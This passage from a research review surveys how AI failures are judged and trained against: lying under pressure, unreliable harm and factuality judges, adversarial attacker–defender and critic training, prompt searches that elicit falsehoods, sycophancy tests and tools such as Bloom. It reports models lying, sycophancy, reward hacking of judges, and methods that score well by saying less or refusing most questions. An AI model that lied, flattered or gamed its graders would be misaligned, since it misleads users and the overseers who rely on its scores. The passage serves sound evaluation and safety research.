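Ren and colleagues ran 1,500 such examples on 30 models in early 2025. Among the best-known models, which are now old, the share of examples that drew a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). Small models scored higher on honesty partly because they often had no consistent belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of cases, but its beliefs were accurate in only 23.0%. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out cases without a belief, but a high score for truthfulness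 is still poor evidence of honesty.

The verdicts are fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, their results matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of role, whether it had told the truth, and its answers agreed with the test in 83.6% of clear cases.

The test would be less reliable on prompts written by an attacker. It excludes prompts that claim new evidence, because a model that changes its answer may simply have changed its mind. It also leaves out matters of opinion and lies of omission, so the car dealer's chatbot would pass. And it doesn't check for an intent to mislead, because people wrote every prompt so that a false answer would plausibly deceive someone. An attacker that writes its own prompts would have no incentive to stay within these limits. It could invent a convincing study and be rewarded for exposing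 a lie when the model had only updated its view.

Evasion is also a problem because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that never commits itself gets a perfect score. Evasion is therefore a fallback response with the same drawback as "I don't know". The defender could also close the gap between its neutral answers and the ones it gives under pressure by making the neutral answers just as false. A developer would therefore need to score the accuracy of the neutral answers as well.

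### Harm is not a crisp category either

Harm is not easy to judge either. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents the classifier that later served as the judge in Self-RedTeam. For its test set, three people labelled each of 1,725 prompts and answers. Kappa measures their agreement, with 0 meaning they agreed only as often as chance would produce and 1 meaning they always agreed. It was 0.50 on whether an answer was harmful, which is moderate at best, and 0.72 on whether the answer was a refusal.

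The classifier was also better at detecting refusals than harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 88.6 out of 100 for refusals and 75.4 for harmful answers. The harm score fell to 68.4 for answers to adversarial prompts, the kind that matters most in attacker–defender training. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on all three.

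The clearest judgment in safety training is whether the model refused. When a request is plainly harmful, that is most of what a judge needs to know, and refusals look much the same whatever the subject. An abstention is just as easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether the model should have abstained.

Harm judges get much worse under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other harm judges did little better than chance. This was a harder test than ordinary conversations, because the first judge had already flagged every answer in the sample. Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed, so the audit doesn't show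 how much harm that judge missed.

The human labels in the audit were more consistent than one might expect from Rao and colleagues' figures. The researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts. One likely reason is that the labellers had a narrow question to answer. They rated how far the model had complied with the request and ignored whether its instructions would work, so they didn't need to know any chemistry to label a recipe for a nerve agent.

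A developer can accept that simplification, because a model that refuses to write a useless recipe loses almost nothing. The same shortcut would do damage in a judge of factual accuracy, because if the judge flagged statements that merely sound false, the defender would learn to avoid saying true things that are surprising.

### How well current judges do

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on different objectives in the same format. Each judge was given a prompt with four answers, one of which was right, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows the scores, in percent, of four judges near the top of the ranking. "Staying on topic" means picking the answer that responds properly to an ordinary request, and is the closest of these tests to general helpfulness.

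| Judge | Safety | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 96.7 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 91.3 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 86.2 |

All four did better on safety than on factual accuracy, and worst on precise instructions. This supports the idea that toxicity is easier to judge, but the lowest scores have little to do with expertise. A typical precise instruction was to answer without using the letter "u", which a few lines of code can check perfectly. Malik and colleagues used such code to decide which answers were right, and for requirements of this kind a developer needs a tool like that rather than a cleverer judge. The factual scores also need some caution, because two language models labelled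 the answers and the benchmark treats as correct any label that both got wrong.

Newer judges of factual accuracy often agree closely with people. In *DocScope* (2026), judges checked statements against long documents, and their kappa with human labels ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol graded answers to knowledge questions and agreed with human annotators 90% to 93% of the time. Agreement was lower for single claims in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), where the small model GPT-5 nano and two graduate students labelled 200 of them. The model agreed with each student about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. By that measure the judge was as good as a person, but when two people disagree about more than a quarter of the claims, matching a person is weak evidence of being right.

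A judge given the correct facts still makes many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues had people list facts about each image in a set, and an automatic judge checked longer answers against these lists for contradictions. It caught 78.3% of the answers that contained one, but only 63.4% of its flags were correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers given to judges and found that the judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Such judges would also fail to follow a correct reference when what they had learned was wrong.

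Judges are better at recognizing when an answer follows an instruction than when it breaks one. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,011 answers and had people or scripts check each requirement in the instructions. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge tested, had an F1 of 0.91 for requirements that an answer met and 0.68 for those it broke. People scored 0.92 and 0.74. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size that many of the training experiments use, scored 0.30 on broken requirements. Judges trailed people most on requirements about style and social situation, and they had more trouble ranking the answers of stronger models. Skywork-Reward-V2, which leads the table above, ranked whole answers barely better than chance, with a correlation of 0.13 where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

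Judging models differ widely in accuracy on disputed cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only criteria on which four judging models had disagreed. On the hardest of these, Gemini 3 Pro was right 83.0% of the time, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Language models also produced the labels used as correct answers, and these matched human verdicts on 85% of a sample, so some judgments counted as mistakes may be correct.

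Overall quality is harder to score. Malik and colleagues chose tests with right answers partly because people's preferences between answers are subjective. In professional work, experts can at least grade against a list of requirements. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best judge's agreement with legal experts reached a kappa of 0.73. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a written rubric raised the correlation between a judge's scores and finance experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still gave higher marks than the experts.

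The direction of such errors matters as much as their number. For the legal benchmark, GPT-5.4 was chosen over the judge with the highest kappa because its mistakes were more evenly balanced. The other judge was too strict, wrongly failing about three items for every one it wrongly passed. In attacker–defender training, a judge that is too strict creates false successes for the attacker, and one that is too lenient rewards the defender for bad answers.

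### What search does to a judge's errors

A judge can agree with researchers on almost every answer and still be useless for training. In a test reported in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the researchers each decided whether descriptions in 105 answers were faithful, and they agreed on 102 (97%). The judge had called every answer faithful, so it missed all three that weren't, and an attacker trained with it would never have earned a reward.

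A judge can also flag good answers by mistake, and when failures are rare, these false flags can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 10 of them are failures. A judge that catches 90% of failures will flag 9 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 good answers, that adds about 20 false flags, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. The table shows how this proportion changes with the judge's accuracy and the number of failures.

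| Real failures per 1,000 answers | Good answers wrongly flagged | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9 | 2.0 | 82% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.9 | 20.0 | 4% |

The last row shows what happens if training works. As the defender improves, real failures become rarer but false flags remain, so a judge that was adequate at the start can end up raising mostly false flags.

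A developer who knows the judge's error rates can still estimate how often the model fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that uses these rates to correct the estimate. In the simplest version, if *p* is the true failure rate, the judge in the first row flags a share of answers equal to 0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). It flagged 2.88%, and solving for *p* gives the true rate of 1%. But this corrects only the average without identifying which flags are false, and that matters in reinforcement learning because it rewards or penalises individual answers.

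The attacker chooses the questions, so they are not the fixed sample that the arithmetic so far assumes. Suppose the defender fails on 5% of difficult medical questions, and the judge has the same error rates as before. The judge then flags 6.4% of the answers, and most of those flags are correct. Suppose that on another topic the defender is always right, but the truth sounds odd and the judge wrongly flags 30% of the answers. An attacker rewarded for each flag gets nearly five times as much reward on that topic, so it will move there, and none of the failures it finds will be real. The defender, penalised for correct answers, will learn to give more conventional ones.

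Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each good answer, and the chances are independent, an attacker that draws 100 good answers to the same prompt has an 87% chance of getting at least one false flag. Even at 0.2%, the chance is 18%. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* included Best-of-N, an attack of this type that made up to 10,000 attempts per request. It seemed to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false flags.

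The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell, because the later gains came from the smaller models' errors.

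Failures that the judge misses are harder to notice. If a judge passes every answer that is true but misleading, the attacker earns no reward for provoking one, so it isn't trained to find more. The defender gets full reward for such answers, so training may make them more common. A longer search doesn't help, because the attacker's only signal of what counts as a failure comes from the judge.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) call this kind of limit a ceiling, reached when a model has learned every distinction that a frozen judge can make and further training gives it no signal. They train the judge along with the other two models, using pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how the models produced it. For example, they prefer an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks to one written in a single attempt. This worked better than a frozen judge.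 But these pairs teach the judge about general quality and contain no information about what the model believes or what it would have told someone else. If both answers in a pair flatter the user, the judge still learns to prefer the more thorough one.

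## Factual errors: an adversarial critic with an outside checker

A judge of factual accuracy needs less knowledge of its own if someone picks the false statement in advance, or if a program can look up disputed claims. Researchers have used the first method to search for prompts that make a model produce the chosen statement, and the second to train a model on the verdicts.

### Prompts that produce a chosen falsehood

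In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model, which they call an investigator, to write prompts that make a target model assert a given statement. The investigator is an attacker, but they did not train the target on the failures it found.

Training has three steps. First, the target answers a large set of prompts, and the researchers train the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. Second, the investigator writes several prompts for an answer the researchers want, and they train it to favour the ones that make the target most likely to give that answer. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of texts and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. After this step the investigator tends to rely on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat a sentence. Third,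 the researchers run further rounds that penalise prompts like those it has already found.

A target can assert the same falsehood in many wordings, so a second model writes a response that would count as asserting it, and the investigator looks for a prompt that leads to that response.

The falsehoods were 3,600 pairs of a question and a wrong answer from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The target was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each pair and succeeded if the best one drew a response that a language model judged to support the wrong answer. It succeeded on 85.2% of the pairs, which is the "85% hallucination rate" in the paper's abstract. Because this rate counts only the best of 25 prompts, the target's error rate per prompt could be far lower. If the tries were independent, a 7.4% chance of success on each would give 85%. An investigator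 that had only learned to guess prompts from answers already reached 81.7%, so the later steps added little.

The people who compiled TruthfulQA knew that bulls don't react to the colour red, so the judge in this set-up only has to recognise the claim, not establish whether it is true. This limits the search to errors that somebody has already listed. The judge was also weak, because the same Llama model served as target and judge during training. Li and colleagues report some reward hacking of language-model judges in their experiments.

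### Do such prompts resemble real questions?

To elicit the misconception about bulls, the investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, a question a curious person might ask. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, it wrote a first-person passage by someone who has been bitten and feels their blood "being rewritten". The target continued the story and explained the enzyme responsible. The judge counted this as a hallucination, but most readers would call it fiction.

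Li and colleagues reward prompts that read like fluent text, which rules out gibberish but still allows far-fetched prompts, such as ones about vampires. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that many known ways of inducing hallucinations reflect adversarial or unrealistic use. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog likewise notes that prompts found by optimisation are unlikely to occur in that form in real use, and proposes searching for categories of user query in which a model often misbehaves.

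Other researchers restrict the wording. *SECA* (2025) limits its search to coherent rewordings that keep the original meaning. *HACK* (2025) framed questions in 56 ordinary ways, some opening with a polite request for help, and models still hallucinated. Similar phrasing appears in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Factual errors therefore don't depend on strange prompts, and a developer who wants fewer of them in everyday use has little reason to train on such prompts.

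### Why one objection can stand for every requirement

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, use reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. They train one model, the generator, to write answers and another, the critic, to find a flaw in each answer. Unlike an attacker, the critic doesn't change the prompts, so it can't win by asking an impossible question, but it also does nothing to find the questions on which the generator is weakest.

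The method starts by defining an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement of the prompt. For a prompt *s*, let C(*s*) be the set of these requirements. In a biography, each factual claim adds the requirement that it be true. Let R(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if answer *a* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's score is the product of the R values for all requirements in C(*s*).

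Because every value is 0 or 1, the product always equals the smallest value. For example, the values 1, 1, 0, 1 have a product of 0 and a minimum of 0, while 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 1 both ways. The goal can therefore be written as:

maximise, over generators, the average of min R(*s*, *a*, *c*), with the minimum taken over all *c* in C(*s*)

Finding the minimum directly would still mean checking every requirement. Wu and colleagues instead let a critic read the prompt and the answer and name one requirement. The average of R over the critic's choices can never be lower than the minimum. It equals the minimum if the critic names a failed requirement whenever there is one. The most damaging critic therefore gives the same score as checking everything, and the goal becomes:

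maximise over generators, and minimise over critics, the average of R(*s*, *a*, *c*), with *c* chosen by the critic

Suppose a biography contains 20 claims and one is false. A critic that picks one claim at random finds the false one 5% of the time, so the biography scores 0.95 on average. A perfect critic picks it every time, so the biography scores 0.

No trained critic is perfect, and in one respect this helps. Under the exact rule, a biography with one error scores the same as one with ten, so the generator would learn nothing from comparing them. An imperfect critic is more likely to find an error in the biography with ten, so the generator can learn that fewer errors are better.

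The rule uses the worst claim in each answer but averages over prompts, so a single obscure subject can't dominate training as it could in the game behind Self-RedTeam's safety theorem. The model can still fall back on a biography with no checkable claims, which meets every requirement. Wu and colleagues limit this by fixing the number of sentences, although the sentences can still be vague.

### One biography, step by step

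The generator receives a name and an instruction to write a biography of exactly four or eight sentences. A worked example about Albert Einstein in the critic's instructions shows the next step.

1. The biography's second sentence says that Einstein was born in New York City.
2. The critic has to name the sentence with the most clearly verifiable error. It gives a reason (he was born in Ulm, Germany), the sentence number, and the wrong claim in at most eight words.
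3. The checker tests whether the claim really appears in that sentence. Without this test, the critic could earn rewards by inventing errors that the generator never made.
4. If the claim does appear, the checker looks it up in Wikipedia and returns true or false.
5. A false claim earns the critic 1 and the generator 0. If the claim is true, or isn't in the text, the generator gets 1 and the critic 0.

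The example's first sentence is also imprecise, because it credits Einstein with discovering the photoelectric effect, which Heinrich Hertz had observed earlier. The critic may ignore this, since it only has to find the clearest error.

For each person, the generator writes ten biographies and the critic raises four objections to each. DPO then raises the probability of biographies that survived relative to those that failed. It trains the critic in the same way on objections that the checker upheld or rejected. Both start as copies of the same Qwen3 model, so the critic begins with no more knowledge than the generator.

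### What the training achieved

Wu and colleagues used 170 people with Wikipedia biographies, 120 for training and 50 for testing. They measured factual precision with FactScore, a program that splits a text into individual facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. They compared their method with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact during training, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers without looking anything up. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences.

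| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Every fact checked (FactTune-FS) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and checker (RLAC) | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The saving in checks is large because a biography from the untrained model contains about 34 facts, each needing its own check, while the critic's objections take only four checks. The saving was smaller for four-sentence biographies (38,400 checks against 168,735), which contain fewer facts.

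The lead in precision is less secure, because it is only 0.022 on 50 people and FactTune-FS produced slightly more correct facts. Wu and colleagues also used FactScore both to check claims in training and to score the final biographies. If Wikipedia is wrong or incomplete, the model learns to match it and scores higher for doing so.

Precision fell at first, from 0.653 to 0.641. The critic had not yet learned to find real errors, and many of its objections were trivial or wrong. Precision rose once the critic improved.

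The method also worked on programming problems, where the critic proposes a test input instead of a doubtful fact. The checker runs the model's program and a reference solution on that input and compares the outputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over several coding benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the available tests. The critic method used 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs, while the other method used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs. The reference solutions came from the same Qwen model and were filtered with existing tests, so the checker relied on those tests and on running the code, without a stronger model.

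### What happened without a reliable checker or a learning critic

Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-sentence experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B, changing one part at a time. Each total below is the number of correct and incorrect facts combined.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Total | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 31.70 | 0.619 |
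| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 32.67 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 21.54 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 26.42 | 0.817 |

Precision ended slightly below that of the untrained model when random verdicts replaced the checker's. The critic still read each biography and raised objections, so criticism by itself taught the generator nothing about which claims were false. This test is extreme, though, because random verdicts carry no information. A real checker is usually right, and its mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit.

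In the frozen-critic run, the checker worked normally but the critic was not trained. Precision was the highest of the four, but the number of correct facts fell by almost two per biography. Wu and colleagues conclude that the frozen critic inflated precision by making the generator say less. With a trained critic, the number of correct facts rose by about two, and precision was almost as high.

Their interpretation slightly undervalues the frozen critic, which removed more than two thirds of the errors while losing 9% of the correct facts. Most of the improvement therefore didn't need a critic that learns. The trained critic's biographies also contained fewer facts in total than the untrained model's. Compared with the frozen critic, training the critic added 3.81 correct facts and 1.07 incorrect ones. The frozen critic gives the better biographies if one false fact does as much harm as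 four true ones do good, but the trained critic does if each false fact cancels out only one true one. Choosing between them therefore requires the counts of correct facts as well as precision.

A critic that learns has a clearer advantage over a long run. Later in training, the checker found that about 81% of the claims flagged by the frozen critic were true, because the generator had learned to avoid the errors this critic looks for. By the sixteenth round, only about 60% of the claims flagged by the trained critic were true, so it was still finding real errors. Similarly, in the coding experiments, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

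### Other ways to score well by saying less

Training for factual accuracy often changes how much a model says, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* how easily this change can be mistaken for progress. They rebuilt five published training methods, not including RLAC, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and scored all the versions the same way. Apart from two small effects on biographies, no trained version scored significantly better than the original model.

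FAITH had the highest precision on biographies (0.374, against 0.351 for the untrained model), but its biographies contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 before training. Its training data and reward had favoured short answers to quiz questions, so the model gave short answers when asked for biographies too.

FLAME raised the model's accuracy on the short questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model attempted fewer questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. The released model for a third method, KnowRL, showed a similar effect. It declines most questions in one test, and its score rises because the metric excludes refusals.

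A model can also score well by adding true but irrelevant claims. The reward in FactGRPO counts any claim that the evidence supports, and 36% of its biographies contained true statements that didn't address the request. The reward doesn't penalize this padding but may not have caused it, since the other models that wrote at length padded at least as often. RLAC doesn't penalize padding either. Its critic checks only whether a claim is false, so the generator can fill a biography with trivia that is unlikely to be wrong.

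These comparisons are also limited because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a small model, with less computing power than the original papers used. Longer training might have helped, particularly for FactGRPO, which received a tenth of the optimisation used in its original paper.

### When the encyclopedia has no answer

RLAC's checker returns only true or false, so it cannot mark a true claim as undecided when Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

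To measure how much the choice of source affects fact-checking, Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia, and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

They also labelled 300 claims by hand to test the web-based checker. Among the claims on which both labellers agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. That pattern would be a problem for a method like RLAC, whose critic is rewarded when the checker rejects a claim and could learn to seek out true claims that the checker wrongly rejects. Nobody has measured how often this happens in RLAC, which uses a different checker.

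Many subjects have no reference to check answers against. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied RLAC to tasks such as recognising humour and intent, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. Accuracy on questions about people's intentions rose from 55.3% to 56.8%, but the score for detecting humour fell from 63.1 to 62.0.

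When nobody can look up an answer, the most useful thing a model can do is say how sure it is, or abstain when it isn't sure enough.

### Rewarding calibrated abstention

If a model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Training under this rule can drift into constant abstention, as Gao and colleagues found with KARL's predecessors. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove why this drift can continue even when the penalty for straying from the starting model should stop it.

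Let σ be the probability that the model answers. In their analysis, the reward and the penalty both act on the model with a strength proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model answers less often, the pressure towards silence and the pressure to resume answering both weaken. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

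Their proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the prompts share parameters, so that what the model learns from hard questions spreads to easy ones. Within ten training steps, the rule made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered.

Che and colleagues also find that GRPO can erase the effect of the penalty size the developer chose, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose seven of eight answers are abstentions and one is wrong. The wrong answer's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +√7. So once the model rarely answers, training pushes it to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, even if the developer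 had asked for 90% confidence.

Their solution is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for each correct answer, plus 1 − (Y − *c*)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 from the second term and a wrong one earns 0.36. The model gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of being right. After training, the developer picks a confidence threshold and shows "I don't know" in place of any answer below it. The developer can set a higher threshold for drug doses than for film trivia without retraining the model.

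Other groups keep abstention in training but vary its reward by question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that use a search engine, the reward for abstaining is roughly 1 minus the model's estimated success rate on that question. If the success rate is 0.8, answering is worth 0.8 and abstaining about 0.2. If it is 0.1, answering is worth 0.1 and abstaining about 0.9. The model receives a further penalty if it starts refusing too much. Because the success rate is estimated from a small number of attempts, *CalibraRL* (2026) bases the reward on the probability that the true rate is below a threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead used a fixed reward and found that a moderate one reduced wrong answers without severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

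All of these methods need correct answers during training, so they still need a checker. They also depend on the model staying cautious on new subjects, and there is some evidence that it does. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with KARL on general-knowledge questions and tested it on biomedical ones, which also had known answers. Wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and correct answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%.

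### Leaving out the doubtful parts

A long answer usually mixes things the model knows with things it doesn't, so abstaining from the whole answer discards a lot of correct information. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with leaving out only what the model doesn't know, on five sets of questions that call for long answers. Their score combines precision with the number of correct facts, so a model can't raise it just by saying less. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain from whole answers cut its average score from 65.6 to 30.2.

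Their own method works on single steps of the model's reasoning. A program checks the claims in each step against web search results and labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. Luo and colleagues train the model to produce both the labels and the edited answer itself, so it doesn't need a search engine when it answers. Qwen3-8B's average score rose to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training with a stronger model as teacher.

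Like RLAC, the method uses outside evidence to find weak claims, but it also trains the model to mark claims it is unsure of. This lets the model keep the sound parts of an answer on subjects where no checker is available. How well this works depends on whether the model still judges its own knowledge accurately on those subjects, which a test scored against web evidence can't measure.

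## Sycophancy: comparing answers to paired prompts

Developers can often test for sycophancy without the source of correct answers that training against factual errors needs. The failure is a difference between two of the model's own answers, so a developer can ask a question neutrally, ask it again with the user's opinion attached, and see whether the answer changes.

### The same question with and without an opinion

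Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, built a version of this test that needs no judging model. They showed the model being tested each multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability it assigned to each letter.

The obvious measure is how often the answer changes. But that rate mixes how strongly the user's claim pulled on the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate two quantities:

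gap = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap on the bare question − gap once the claim is added

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and option B 10%, so the gap is about 2.1. After the user suggests B, the probabilities are 45% and 40%. The push of 2.0 has shrunk the gap to 0.1, but the model keeps its answer. On another question, the model starts at 50% and 30%, a gap of 0.5, and the same push would change its answer. A count of changed answers would record sycophancy only on the second question, although the user influenced the model equally on both.

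Merely mentioning an option might make the model more likely to choose it, so the researchers include a control sentence that names B as one of the listed options without endorsing it. In ordinary conversation, answers vary at random, so a developer also needs several answers to each version of the prompt to know that the opinion caused the change.

Yao and colleagues ran the test on 13 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects in conversation mostly appeared later, when developers trained the models as assistants. If the objection named an alternative, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

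### What the comparison misses

A model that gives the same wrong answer in both versions passes, like the one that always misstates triphosgene's boiling point.

When testing for flattery, developers often have no neutral version of the prompt to compare with. If a user asks for comments on a business plan and the model praises it excessively, the prompt may contain no user opinion to remove. The developer could present the plan as a stranger's and check whether the model praises it less. That tests whether the model favours the user, but a model that praises everybody's plans would pass.

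The comparison also wrongly counts a justified change of answer as a failure when the user has supplied evidence, as with the misread load table. Researchers avoid this by using unsupported claims, such as "I think the answer is B", but this leaves out many of the disagreements that matter in practice.

### Searching from a written description

When a prompt has no neutral version, a developer can describe the failure and have a model look for it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Anthropic that does this in four stages. Here is how it would handle "delusional sycophancy", which roughly means going along with a user's delusions.

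1. A model reads the description, and any example conversations, and writes out what the behaviour involves and how it might arise.
2. It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
3. It plays the user in each scenario, adjusting to the replies, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

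Gupta and colleagues measured delusional sycophancy and three other behaviours in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. Their main measure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Bloom's developers checked the judge in two ways. First, they scored 40 conversations by hand, and the scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Agreement was best at the extremes, which is where it matters for a cut-off of 7. Second, they instructed models to show ten odd traits, hid those instructions from the judge, and compared the results with ordinary versions of the same models. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

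This is decent evidence that the tool works in general, but weaker evidence that it works for sycophancy. The 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four. A model instructed to show a trait probably shows it more plainly than a model that flatters by habit. The results also depend on which model plays the user. With GPT-5 in that role, one of the planted traits barely showed up, though other models brought it out easily.

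Bloom doesn't learn from one conversation to the next which approaches work on a given model, so it is a weaker attacker than those in the safety experiments. *BLOOM-WILT*, an extension tested on four small models, adds this learning. In a test of whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model would encourage self-harm, revising the simulated user's strategy between attempts raised the average score from 51% to 66% of the maximum. Most of the further rise to 100% came from steering the Qwen model's own choice of words, which a user can't do.

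Rare behaviours are also hard to train against. If a model shows a behaviour once in 10,000 answers, an attacker in training will almost never see a success to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed the propensity bound to address this. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, researchers sample answers from a modified version of the target model that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjust for how likely the original would have been to give those answers. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a short profile of the lab, the result is a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's answers meet a written criterion.

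As a simplified example, suppose the modified target flatters the user in half of its answers, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give each of those answers. The original's total probability of giving them is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%. Its true rate of flattery is at least that high, because it may also flatter in ways the sample missed. A prompt that raises the estimate to 0.1% can earn the attacker more reward, even though a few dozen attempts with either prompt would probably produce no flattering answers.

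The estimate still depends on a judge that applies the criterion correctly, and search tends to find cases the judge gets wrong. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, used automated search to collect over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To correct such errors, people labelled conversations that the search had found, and a language model rewrote the rubric wherever the judge had disagreed with them. The researchers repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human labels. A rubric for sycophancy would probably need similar revision, since the criterion "agrees with the user" would also count a model that agrees with a user who is right.

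These tools find and count failures, but neither Gupta and colleagues nor Chowdhury and colleagues trained the models on what they found.

### Pressure that lasts for 25 turns

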